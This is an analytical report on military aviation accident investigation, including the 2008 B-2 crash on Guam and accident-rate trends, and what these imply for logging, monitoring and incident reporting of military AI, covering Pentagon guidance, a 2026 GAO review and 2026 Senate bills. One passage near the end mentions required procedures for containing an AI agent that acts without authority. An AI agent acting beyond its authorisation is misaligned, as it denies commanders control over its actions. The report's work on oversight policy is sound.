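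American courts, including the Supreme Court in 1984, have upheld the privilege. They reasoned that releasing the analysis could make investigators less candid, according to the Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because a service would have to run comparable investigations without the privilege. A federal law that the U.S. Air Force quotes in its accident reports bars courts from treating the accident investigator's opinion on the cause as evidence.

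The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check whether a service found the real cause or acted on it. This matters because a board may be investigating its own superiors. *Military Aircraft Safety*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted that earlier studies had questioned investigators' independence because of their ties to the command that had the accident.

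### From a damp sensor to a new procedure

In February 2008, a B-2 bomber crashed on Guam seconds after take-off. Both pilots ejected and survived, but the $1.4 billion aircraft was a total loss. *The Unknown Known*, a NASA safety presentation (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), reconstructs the accident from the Air Force's public report.

The B-2 calculates its speed and its angle to the oncoming air from 24 pressure sensors in its skin. About an hour before take-off, an error message appeared, and technicians recalibrated the sensors following the published procedure. Three sensors were damp, so the technicians unknowingly set them to read correctly only when wet. At 10:29 the crew switched on the sensor heaters, as their checklist required. These three sensors dried out and began to give false readings.

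During the take-off run, a caution light came on for several seconds and went out. The cockpit display showed that the aircraft had passed 100 knots, the speed for deciding whether to continue, and the crew carried on. The aircraft was 12 knots slower than displayed. Just after lift-off, the flight computers wrongly calculated that the nose was too low and pitched it up by 30 degrees. The bomber stalled, and its left wing hit the ground.

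Investigators could find the 12-knot error from the flight measurements but not from the pilots' memories, because the pilots had seen only the displayed speed. They could not tell from the measurements why the sensors were wrong. To understand the system well enough, they had to consult design engineers who had left the B-2 programme more than ten years earlier.

The Air Force stopped flying its other 20 B-2s for almost two months. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the safety board found a problem with the flight controls, and that the Air Force ordered a modification to every B-2. Flying resumed in mid-April, before the public report came out in June. According to Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, technicians must now turn on the heaters before they calibrate the sensors, and they inspect the whole system more rigorously. The general who presented the findings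 blamed the procedure rather than any individual.

With only 20 aircraft left, even many years without a similar crash would have been weak evidence that the fix worked. The Air Force could still be confident in the fix because the investigators had worked out how the moisture caused the crash.

After an ordinary accident, someone also has to make sure that safety recommendations are carried out. General David Allvin (2021) told Congress that every Air Force command has a board that manages them "until closure". But a written warning may not prevent an accident. In her letter, Warren recounts that Lockheed Martin warned F-35 users in April 2024 about faults in the sensors that detect whether the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. In January 2025, ice in the landing gear of an F-35 in Alaska made those sensors indicate that the jet was on the ground while it was flying. The pilot spent almost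 an hour on the phone with the company's engineers before losing control and ejecting.

### The warning nobody wrote down

Some maintainers had known about the B-2's damp sensors since 2006. During an earlier deployment to Guam, they began using the heaters to dry the sensors before calibration, on the advice of the contractor's engineers. The technique worked, but nobody added it to the official procedure, and only some technicians learned it. O'Connor and Lloyd explain that the error messages usually appeared in the rush before a flight, when crews documented repairs in less detail, and that people thought a calibration error would affect only the altimeter.

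A near-miss report in 2006 might have saved the aircraft. Such reports are also useful because minor events are much more common than disasters. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) counted 300 accidents in the most serious category, Class A, in fiscal years 2013 to 2018, and 5,281 in the much less serious Class C.

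Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard causes two serious accidents and 36 minor ones a year, and that a fix halves both. One serious accident in the following year would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because there was a 41% chance of having one or none without it. Eighteen minor accidents would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of having 18 or fewer without the fix is below 0.1%. Both percentages assume that the accidents are independent. However, a fall in minor accidents is evidence of a fall in serious ones only if they share a cause. The commission found that most Class C accidents on the ground involved maintenance, while most accidents in flight involved aircrew errors, so a fall in ground accidents wouldn't show that flying had become safer.

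Pentagon instructions already required the services to collect early warnings by analysing recorder data from normal flights, gathering voluntary reports from crews, having observers watch routine flights and studying simulator sessions. The commission found that the Pentagon did not enforce these instructions. It also quoted Captain John Boone, director of the Navy's aviation safety school, who suggested that squadrons investigate some near misses as thoroughly as a crash.

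Some faults give little warning. In 2022, turbulence from another F-35 disrupted an F-35's air data and contributed to a crash in Utah. Aviation Week's *Wake Turbulence Caused 2022 F-35 Crash, Investigation Shows* reports that turbulence had not previously affected this system in 600,000 flight hours.

### What happened to the accident rate

The services measure safety by the number of Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Class A now covers any accident that kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million.

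| Fiscal years | Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours, all services | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | about 4.3 | GAO |
| Mid-1990s | 1.5 | GAO |
| 2007–2012 | 1.41 | National Commission on Military Aviation Safety |
| 2013–2018 | 1.33 | National Commission on Military Aviation Safety |
| 2019 | 1.82 | National Commission on Military Aviation Safety |
| 2020 | 1.30 | Warren |
| 2021 | 1.08 | Warren |
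| 2022 | 1.64 | Warren |
| 2023 | 1.48 | Warren |
| 2024, first ten months | 2.02 | Warren |

These figures are not strictly comparable. The cost threshold was $1 million in 2006, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward Zero Mishaps*. Each increase since then has removed some accidents from the count, while rising repair costs have added others. The sources also define accidents differently. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rising Safety* gives a preliminary Air Force rate of 0.44 for 2014, but the commission, which included accidents on the ground, calculated 0.72. Warren's figures cover only crewed aircraft.

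Recording does not explain all of the long decline in accident rates. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents*, the Air Force's rate fell sharply in the late 1940s and 1950s, before flight recorders were widespread even on airliners. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2009) reports that the Air Force credited a later improvement to more crew training and stricter adherence to procedures, and also cites better engineering and maintenance. Investigations contributed to some of these changes, as they did to the B-2 procedure, but engines would have become more reliable anyway. No service left recorders out of half its aircraft for comparison, so the separate effect of recording is hard to measure.

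US airlines provide somewhat better evidence. After a series of crashes in the 1990s, airlines, manufacturers and the government formed a partnership to share safety data, choose fixes and check whether they worked. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 83% by 2007, slightly more than the partnership's goal of 80% in ten years. Airlines also installed better warning equipment in that period, so the partnership was probably not the only cause.

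The commission found many reasons why military aviation safety had stopped improving. Pilots were flying too few hours, experienced mechanics were leaving, both groups had too many other duties, and budgets arrived late. A flight recorder can help investigators discover that a pilot lacked practice, but it doesn't increase the hours pilots fly.

The services also made poor use of the information they had. Leaders of their safety centres told the commission that the same accidents happened "year after year". About seven in ten Class A reports included at least one standard human-error code, but only three in ten Class C reports did, which made it hard to search the reports for patterns. A Pentagon safety council that was supposed to meet every quarter did not meet from fiscal year 2010 until July 2018.

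Congress created a Joint Safety Council in 2022, and accident rates were higher in 2024 than in 2022. The increase doesn't show that the council failed, since it could not quickly replace experienced mechanics. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports 54 Class A accidents in 2024 and 39 in 2025. This drop could be luck, since a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time if the risk and the flying hours were the same in both years.

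The services' results then diverged. Walsh (2026) reported in *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* that by late May 2026 the Air Force had its lowest accident rate of the decade, but the Navy had recorded 16 Class A aviation accidents in fiscal 2026, its most since 2014. In July, Gliha and Freeman (2026) found in *Severe non-combat military aviation ‘mishaps’ up from 2025, data shows* that the total for all branches had already passed that of 2025.

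### What a log for military AI has to contain

The commission's figures cover training and routine operations, so they would not include a drone that flew perfectly but struck the wrong truck in combat. An armed force that wants to learn from such mistakes has to define and count them separately. For example, it could count a wrong target that an operator rejected as a near miss.

Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that national-security systems be auditable and traceable. An auditable system yields the information that people need to check whether it complies with rules and standards. A traceable one lets them understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. To reconstruct a particular engagement, investigators would need at least the following records, some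 of which bills now before Congress would require:

| What to record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings, such as the confidence required to mark a target | To run the same software again |
| Inputs, including images, sensor settings and any database entries | To separate bad data from bad software |
| Outputs and confidence, including marks the software later withdrew | To know what it recommended at each moment |
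| What was on the operator's screen, and what the operator did | To judge whether the operator could have noticed the error |
| Times, from synchronised clocks | To put events in the right order |
| Communications state, including delays and lost messages | To establish what information had arrived |
| A check against alteration | To know that nobody has edited the rest |

The communications state is easy to leave out of a record because each side tends to record only what it sends. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people. *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the key factor was two broken radio transmissions, which left the helicopter crew without critical details from air traffic control. A recording made only in the control tower could have shown that the controller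 gave the details, but not that the crew missed them.

Engineers can make alterations visible with a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes if the data change. The code for each record is calculated from the record and the previous code:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).

If someone edits record 40, its code and every later code no longer match. A forger could recalculate them all, so the unit must regularly send its latest code to an office it does not control. Neither measure stops a faulty sensor from writing false data.

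### An engagement with one entry missing

Suppose that the imaginary brigade now has an armed drone, which fires only when its operator approves. The log of one attack contains these entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:04 | The software marks a vehicle as armoured, with 91% confidence |
| 14:02:07 | The vehicle turns, confidence falls to 48%, and the software withdraws the mark |
| 14:02:10 | The operator approves the attack |
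| 14:02:31 | The missile destroys a civilian truck |

The log also holds the video, the software version and proof that nobody altered it, but it does not show when each image reached the operator's screen.

If the radio link had its usual delay of half a second, the mark disappeared from the screen two and a half seconds before the operator approved the attack. The operator may have missed the change or ignored it, so the brigade should improve its training and make it more obvious when a mark is withdrawn. But if jamming had stretched the delay to five seconds, the screen still showed an armoured vehicle at 14:02:10. More training would then help little, and engineers should make the software refuse an approval based on an old image.

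Both explanations fit every entry in the log. The operator might sincerely remember seeing the mark, but people under stress misremember details, and this operator has a reason to prefer one version. Recording when each image arrived would have settled the question, provided the drone's and operator's clocks agreed. If they were three seconds apart, investigators could get even the order of events wrong.

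### Objections to logging

Small drones have little room for extra equipment, but they can usually store their own video. At five megabits per second, video takes up 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so a four-hour flight fits on an ordinary memory card. Transmitting the video is harder. On a weak link of 250 kilobits per second, the last 30 seconds would take ten minutes to send, too long for a drone that is about to explode on its target. The drone could instead send one compressed image of about 50 kilobytes with each mark, which takes 1.6 seconds. The control station can also record everything that reaches the operator without adding traffic to the link.

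A drone that flies without a communications link and destroys itself leaves no log. During exercises, an armed force could fit some of these drones with recorders and dummy warheads, then recover the recorders afterwards. The recordings would provide evidence about the software in general but could not explain a particular strike.

An enemy who captures a drone might read its log and learn where it came from or what its software fails to recognise. Encryption largely solves this, because the drone can carry a key that only encrypts new records while the key that decrypts them stays at headquarters. A drone could also erase its memory after a crash, but that might destroy the evidence of why it crashed. Encrypting the log seems better for most systems, especially since an enemy with the drone may be able to study the recognition software directly.

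Secrecy is a stronger reason to restrict access to the logs than to avoid keeping them. A large record of errors would help an enemy, as Maven's error rates would, so it should be classified and perhaps stored in several places. Under the safety privilege, the services can already circulate sensitive findings among the people who need them without publishing them. But secrecy also makes it easier to hide embarrassing failures. Inspectors with security clearances, from outside the command that uses the system, could reduce that risk.

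Operators may fear that a log will end up in court, and might then avoid the system or discuss their doubts where they won't be recorded. Extending the safety privilege to AI incidents would help with witness statements, but it should not hide the log from criminal investigators. States have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes, and an operator who knowingly approves an attack on civilians should not be able to keep the record secret. Logs can also protect operators. In the invented engagement, a record of the five-second delay would show that the operator had relied on an outdated image. Commanders may have more to fear, since logs could reveal that they demanded far more approvals than anyone could check properly.

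Perhaps the most serious technical objection is that a log can record a neural network's output without explaining it. The B-2 investigators could trace a false reading to water in a sensor, but an output of "91% armoured vehicle" may come from millions of calculations with no single faulty part. Engineers could still run the same software on the stored image of the truck, then remove its shadow or change the brightness to see when the answer changes. They would need the original image or something close to it, because heavily compressed video may produce a different result.

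Suppose the tests show that the software often mistakes trucks with tarpaulins for armoured vehicles in low sun. The brigade can require a second check in those conditions, and developers can collect more examples for retraining, even if nobody fully understands the error. This fix is weaker than the B-2's, because the software might make the same mistake in conditions the engineers didn't try. The brigade would have to keep checking new cases after the change.

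## The Pentagon's responsible AI guidance and the 2026 review of ten projects

The Pentagon already recommends procedures for logging an AI system's mistakes, retraining its operators and monitoring it for drift. Outside the rules for autonomous weapons, though, it largely leaves project teams to decide whether to follow these recommendations. In October 2026 the GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, published a survey of ten AI projects that is probably the best public evidence of how teams make that choice.

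### The six tenets

In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memorandum on how the Department of Defense (2021) should put its ethical principles for AI into practice. It covers all of the department's AI, from weapons to office software, so it is much broader than Directive 3000.09. One principle calls for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. Another is that people must be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in ways nobody intended. The memorandum sets out six tenets for carrying out the principles:

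| Tenet | What the department should do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Set up oversight, both centrally and in each service and agency |
| Warfighter trust | Train users, and include real-time monitoring, measures of the software's confidence and users' feedback in testing |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Develop tools and policies for managing risk as it buys and uses AI |
| Requirements validation | Write responsible AI into the formal requirements for AI systems |
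| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with other agencies, universities, companies and allies |
| AI workforce | Recruit, train and keep people who can do this work |

The fourth tenet may have the most practical effect, because contractors build what the requirements specify. If the requirements for a targeting program omit an error log, the military will have to pay extra for one later or do without.

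The memorandum sets no penalty for a team that ignores the tenets. Hicks gave a new Responsible AI Working Council 150 days to write a plan for carrying out the tenets. In 2022 the department published the plan, which has 64 lines of effort.

### What the toolkit recommends

The Responsible AI Toolkit turns the tenets into steps for project teams. According to Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, which outlines these steps, a team should test a system before fielding it, in realistic conditions and on the hardware units will use. The team should also teach operators the system's limits and typical errors, then check whether the training worked. Such a check might have been a real change for the Patriot crews of 2003, who were certified largely for performing set drills.

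The team should also log failures, decide how it will investigate their root causes, and give people a way to report concerns. The toolkit covers whistleblower protection and redress for people harmed by the system.

Tradewind AI's outline calls for continuous monitoring once the system is in use. Teams should look for drift, misuse, unplanned uses and operators who are losing the skill to work without the software. They should be able to restore an earlier version, keep users' training up to date and decide in advance when to retire the system. They should also record lessons in one shared repository and near misses in another. If a new model made the imaginary brigade's drone mark civilian trucks, the brigade could reinstall the old model and record the near miss. Another brigade could then find the record before installing the same update.

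The toolkit is thorough, but it is easy to comply with on paper. One of its questions is "Is there an incident reporting and response process in place?" A unit with a mailbox that nobody reads could answer yes. The steps for deployment and use do not specify a maximum error rate or how many cases to check. This is reasonable, because no single number would suit both a missile and a program that sorts invoices. But each project then needs someone with the expertise to choose these numbers and the authority to enforce them.

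Some teams could not use the tools at all. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the GAO review, reports that the Marine Corps told the auditors the tools were unavailable on its classified systems. The Air Force's problem was that its suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data or algorithms.

### What the auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the department was carrying out the guidance. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

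EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to June–August 2025 and gives the fullest account of the answers.

| Subject | Answers about the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements | Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements were aligned with the tenets |
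| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven said it would happen, three did not know |
| Oversight | All ten had taken at least one step; nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to |

The first result is less alarming than it looks, because teams find risks only by looking for them. The four offices that had identified none may be more worrying, unless their projects were very simple or had barely begun.

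"Don't know" is also a better answer than "no". Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, when a team may not have planned its monitoring. But monitoring is also easiest to plan at that stage, because the developer can still choose what the software records and how the data will reach the people who check it. The seven who answered "yes" were describing an intention, and the survey did not test whether monitoring took place.

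The GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, finding uncertain monitoring in three of the ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Officials had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the real total was higher. Of those 378, between about 25 and 245 could therefore have uncertain monitoring.

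The survey also came before Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, so that strategy cannot explain the answers. The neglect had already begun by late 2024, when the working council stopped meeting under the previous administration. It did not meet again until August 2025. Officials said staff had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk. Officials in four parts of the department told the auditors that during those months they had problems the council could have helped with.

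By April 2026, according to EconoTimes, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were still unfinished. The Responsible AI Division, the central office that supports this work, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

The GAO recommended that the department define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets, and address the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar problems. One of these was to set a timeline for defining which staff count as its AI workforce. The GAO lists that recommendation as open, and as of September 2025 the department had sent no update since its August 2024 plan.

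The department agreed to both new recommendations by email. On 22 October, only eight days after the report came out, the GAO confirmed to NPR that the department had carried out neither. A charter should be easy to write, but filling the posts is harder and would conflict with what officials had told the auditors about the reorganisation.

The guidance has had some effect, since every project had taken at least one step towards oversight. It is hard to tell how much more a binding rule would have achieved. Czyz pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, "not a department instruction". But the Pentagon had binding instructions to collect early warnings of aviation accidents, and the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety found that it did not enforce them. A requirement to monitor AI might fare no better unless someone checked the results and could withhold money or approval.

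One argument for leaving the measures voluntary is that a mandatory rule could waste experts' time by requiring the same monitoring for a maintenance chatbot as for a targeting program. The rule could avoid this by applying only to systems whose mistakes can kill people.

### The policy of speed

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War told its staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy also contains the 30-day target for deploying new commercial models.

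A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in law. Teams can already ignore the tenets without a waiver, so the board's power matters more for binding department policy. On a plain reading, that power would extend to parts of Directive 3000.09, which the strategy does not mention.

The under secretary for research and engineering set up the board. Since August 2025, the under secretary has also overseen the Chief Digital and AI Office, which includes the Responsible AI Division, according to the GAO. The office previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. One official therefore oversees both the division that promotes the safeguards and the board that can waive them. That could help settle disputes quickly, but the division has lost its direct route to a more senior official when it disagrees.

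The strategy does include a kind of monitoring. Teams must give operators AI systems, gather their feedback within days, and measure how much operators use each system and how it affects the mission. Officials will base funding mainly on these two measures. Unless the measure of "mission impact" includes mistakes, a bad system would look successful if its crew accepted every recommendation.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed in June, puts more emphasis on assurance. It ordered a training curriculum on what current AI can and cannot do, a strategy for AI risk management and assurance, and standard methods for testing AI and checking it after fielding. All three were due within 120 days, by 3 October, but the strategy and test methods first go to White House officials for review and may never be published in full. The memorandum also defines "AI incident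 response" to include recovery from an unintentional decline in performance. Its public text never uses the term again, so it doesn't require anyone to respond to such an incident, though a classified annex might.

Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum does not identify an office responsible for assurance. This is a little unfair, since the memorandum assigns the test methods to the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. They are right that it directs no money to the work. They also attribute the one-month deadline to the memorandum, but it only calls for access to new models "without delay".

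### Does delay cost lives?

The White House argues that AI can protect American troops and make attacks more precise, which would spare civilians. If so, each month of testing also harms people whom the systems would have protected, and this harm is easy to overlook because it won't appear in accident reports. Delay also raises the risk of losing a war. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the US strategy's premise as a race in which the side that learns and fields fastest wins. The Navy accepts the same trade-off in its own AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

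The complaint about slow procedures has considerable merit. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, a December 2025 Military.com article, cites a GAO finding that 79 major weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. Any AI model would be out of date after 12 years.

Suppose a new system for detecting enemy drones saves two soldiers a month if it works (the numbers in this example are invented). It may also have a hidden fault, such as directing fire at friendly helicopters, that means it causes five more deaths a month than it prevents. The army has three options. It can test for six months and be certain of finding any fault, field the system immediately and notice nothing all year, or field it immediately with monitoring that finds any fault after two months, and then withdraw it.

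| Average net lives saved in the first year | 10% chance of a fault | 40% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of testing first | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Immediate use without monitoring | 15.6 | −9.6 |
| Immediate use with monitoring | 20.6 | 10.4 |

If faults are unlikely, the army does better to skip the long tests even without monitoring, which supports Hegseth's position. If faults are common, immediate use without monitoring leads to more deaths than it prevents. Monitoring gives the best result in both cases because it does not delay the system.

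Testing first is still better when a fault can kill many people quickly. If the faulty system caused 100 deaths a month instead of five, and the chance of a fault were 10%, immediate use with monitoring would save 1.6 lives on average, while testing first would save 10.8. The example also assumes that the monitoring works, which requires staff and checked cases.

The argument from lost lives is a good reason to shorten tests and approvals, at least where a mistake would do limited harm, but a poor reason to give up monitoring. The GAO's review of testing policy describes ways to test faster, such as involving testers early and gathering users' feedback repeatedly. The department fully accepted only seven of the review's 13 recommendations, and the Navy rejected one about agreements for collecting users' feedback.

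### Would operators trust an untested system?

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the 30-day target defeats its own purpose. They expect operators to learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has mapped how it fails. The Pentagon once made a similar argument. Its 2022 plan justified responsible AI partly as a way to speed up adoption, because people would use systems they trusted.

The military's experience supports this up to a point. Pilots accepted Auto GCAS largely because it gave so few false alarms. Hawley believes the restrictions imposed after the Patriot shootdowns left that system almost unused. The Army lost more use of Patriot to those failures than it would have to a few more weeks of crew training.

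But people can also trust an untested system too readily. Israeli officers described approving Lavender's recommendations in about 20 seconds, and some Central Command staff reportedly relied too much on Maven. Operators who are short of time may welcome any software that speeds up their work, especially if they never learn about its mistakes. Distrust would slow the adoption of a bad system, but if operators trusted it, its errors would get through, and a commander who looked only at how often they used it would miss the problem.

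Moving quickly has not always produced results either. The department set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading AI projects, but Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the date and has not explained the projects' status. The missed deadline doesn't show that testing caused the delay or that a slower plan would have done better.

### Cuts to the operational test office

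The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the Pentagon's realistic testing of major weapons. Because it helps set data standards under Directive 3000.09, its staffing affects monitoring as well as tests before fielding. Congress created the office by law in 1983, so the Barrier Removal Board can't waive the office's legal duties, but the secretary can reduce its staff.

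In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth ordered the office to keep only 30 civilian posts and drop any function that the law did not require. He described some of its work as redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled. The civilian cut was therefore deeper than the cut of about half that early reports gave for the whole office.

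GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) suggests a partial recovery in staffing. Its breakdown by unit lists 89 civilian posts in May 2025 (fewer than the 126 given elsewhere), 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided others no longer needed oversight. There were about two programs per civilian post before the cut, nearly six with 30 posts and just under four with 45.

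The GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Breaking Defense reported that some had to oversee programs outside their expertise and that gaps appeared in electronic warfare. Someone who does not understand jamming may not think to test whether a drone's display freezes when its link fails, so the drone could pass its tests with that fault undetected.

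In August 2026, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a critical letter from members of both armed services committees. The members put the planned budget cut at almost 80%, a figure from 2025. They also cited the GAO's finding that the testing office had lost access to its central store of test data for about two months because the order ended support from the contractor that managed it. By the end of July, the department had removed the testing office's unclassified annual reports from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to see what faults testers have already found.

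Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding at the risk of losing independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). According to the letter, the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026. Hegseth's case would be stronger if it had.

Monitoring a language model takes a lot of staff time. In the earlier example of a headquarters using Maven, 2,500 checks at 15 minutes each would take 625 hours, or about a month of full-time work for four people. If the headquarters gets a new model every 30 days, it needs those four people permanently for that one system. The Responsible AI Division, which supports other teams but does not do their checking, had filled only three posts for the whole department.

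Software can do some of the work, such as running a new model on thousands of saved cases overnight and counting how often operators reject its answers. People are still needed to establish whether a building in an old intelligence report is now a school, to investigate mistakes and to teach crews about them, and a board does not provide those people by waiving paperwork.

In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the department to request enough money for the operational test office to do its legal duties. The members who signed Warren's letter believe the department is not complying. But the law leaves room for argument about how much is enough, and Hegseth had already described 30 civilians in his order as sufficient for the office's core legal function.

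## Bills in Congress in 2026 to require monitoring, training and incident records

A law on military AI would bind the Pentagon, which can waive or neglect its own guidance. In the first eight days of June 2026, senators introduced at least four bills that would require some mix of monitoring, operator training and incident records. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) came first, followed by Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) and Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697). Coons and Reed (2026) presented their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* as the first statutory framework for buying, testing and using autonomous weapons that rely on AI.

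Bills like these rarely pass alone, so their sponsors usually try to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of that act, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft's text on autonomous weapons and AI largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. Democrats wrote both bills, but the committee's Republican majority accepted the resulting text.

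The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, on 22 July. An outline from the House Armed Services Committee lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, a framework for deploying new models rapidly, and an update to the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

According to LawAI, which researches law and AI, Congress had put nearly two dozen AI provisions in the previous year's act, including one for a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon already uses.

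### What the Senate bills would require

Because the committee followed the Coons-Reed bill so closely, the last column of this table is also a fair guide to that one.

| | Gillibrand | Schiff | Kelly | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-consequence" AI, including autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to choose or recommend targets | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, each in two risk levels |
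| Training | In place before approval | In place before fielding, with quarterly reviews | Specialist courses, certification, and retraining after updates | Rigorous training, with regular tests of identifying targets manually |
| Monitoring in use | Mechanisms in place before approval | Continuous, "to the greatest extent possible" | No general duty, but some weapons need retesting after significant changes | Consistent monitoring of deployed autonomous weapons |
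| Records of targeting and operators' actions | Logs good enough for an investigation | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions | The same, as far as practicable | The same, as far as practicable |
| Incident reports | From contractors, on security incidents and worrying model behaviour | Central repository of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour | Central repository that includes near misses | Central repository that includes near misses, plus reports from large contractors |
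| Who checks | An under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at least | Three senior officials, plus the director of operational testing | The director of operational testing | One under secretary or a designee, plus the director of operational testing |
| Main exceptions or limits | Requirements apply "as appropriate to the application" | Cyber tools, unarmed platforms, some missile defences, software that only identifies targets | Certification only for weapons that can attack without human supervision | Close variants of a verified system count as verified |

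Gillibrand's bill covers decision-support systems most fully. It treats software that fuses intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations as high-consequence, so a new program like Maven would need logs, monitoring and training before the Pentagon could approve it for operations.

Schiff's bill has the strictest monitoring requirement. The Pentagon would have to watch for changes in a system or its surroundings that call for new tests or a new legal review. But the requirement would not apply to systems that aren't weapons, or to those whose only purpose is to identify potential targets, so it would probably not cover software like Lavender.

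Under the committee's bill, an autonomous weapon belongs in the higher risk level if its failure would put lives at moderate or high risk. Other AI belongs there if it uses protected personal data, or if its failure would severely affect the mission it was built for. A targeting program that mistakes a school for a barracks has arguably failed at its mission, but the definition would be clearer if it mentioned civilian deaths.

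The same bill would limit each verification to three years, an improvement on Directive 3000.09, which sets no date for a reassessment. But if the Pentagon replaced a model every 30 days, it could use about 36 models under one verification, as long as officials judged each one "substantially similar" to the last.

Kelly's bill is the most specific on training. It would require operators to have certification in working with an AI system as well as in running it, practice without GPS or reliable communications, and retraining tied to software updates. The Patriot crews of 2003 were also certified, so the effect of the certification requirement would depend largely on what the new test covered.

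The committee's bill sets separate requirements for AI agents. The Pentagon would have to issue binding security standards for them by 15 December 2027, including continuous monitoring of their behaviour and procedures for containing an agent that acts without authority. The services would have until March 2028 to issue their own guidance. Today's agents will be several generations out of date by then, so the standards would need to avoid depending on how any particular model works.

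### The Senate repository

The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's repository would hold data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's bill details how such a repository would work, though the committee's wording may differ.

The Secretary of Defense would have to require reports of:

- malfunctions that affect the use of force;
- unintended or anomalous behaviour by a weapon;
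- cases in which a system chose a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed";
- failures between people and machines that affect control;
- other safety events that the Secretary adds.

The third item is the most valuable because it would include the wrong targets that operators reject. It covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, so it should apply to targeting software.

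Staff would analyse the reports for trends and send "appropriate findings" to the rest of the department. At least twice a year, Congress would get a classified briefing on the trends, the risks and the corrective actions identified.

The bill would require the Secretary to model these measures on aviation safety reporting, as far as practicable, but it leaves out the safety privilege, which protects witnesses in the services' own accident investigations. Operators could report doubts about a weapon's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal". This covers an operator who complains about the software, but it is less clear that it covers one who admits to approving a target without checking it.

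Schiff's bill would put a similar repository under the director of operational testing. The bill doesn't mention near misses, though "unintended weapon system behaviors" probably includes many of them. It would also let personnel report concerns confidentially, and anonymously where appropriate, but confidentiality wouldn't cover reports of significant misconduct.

### The House reporting programme

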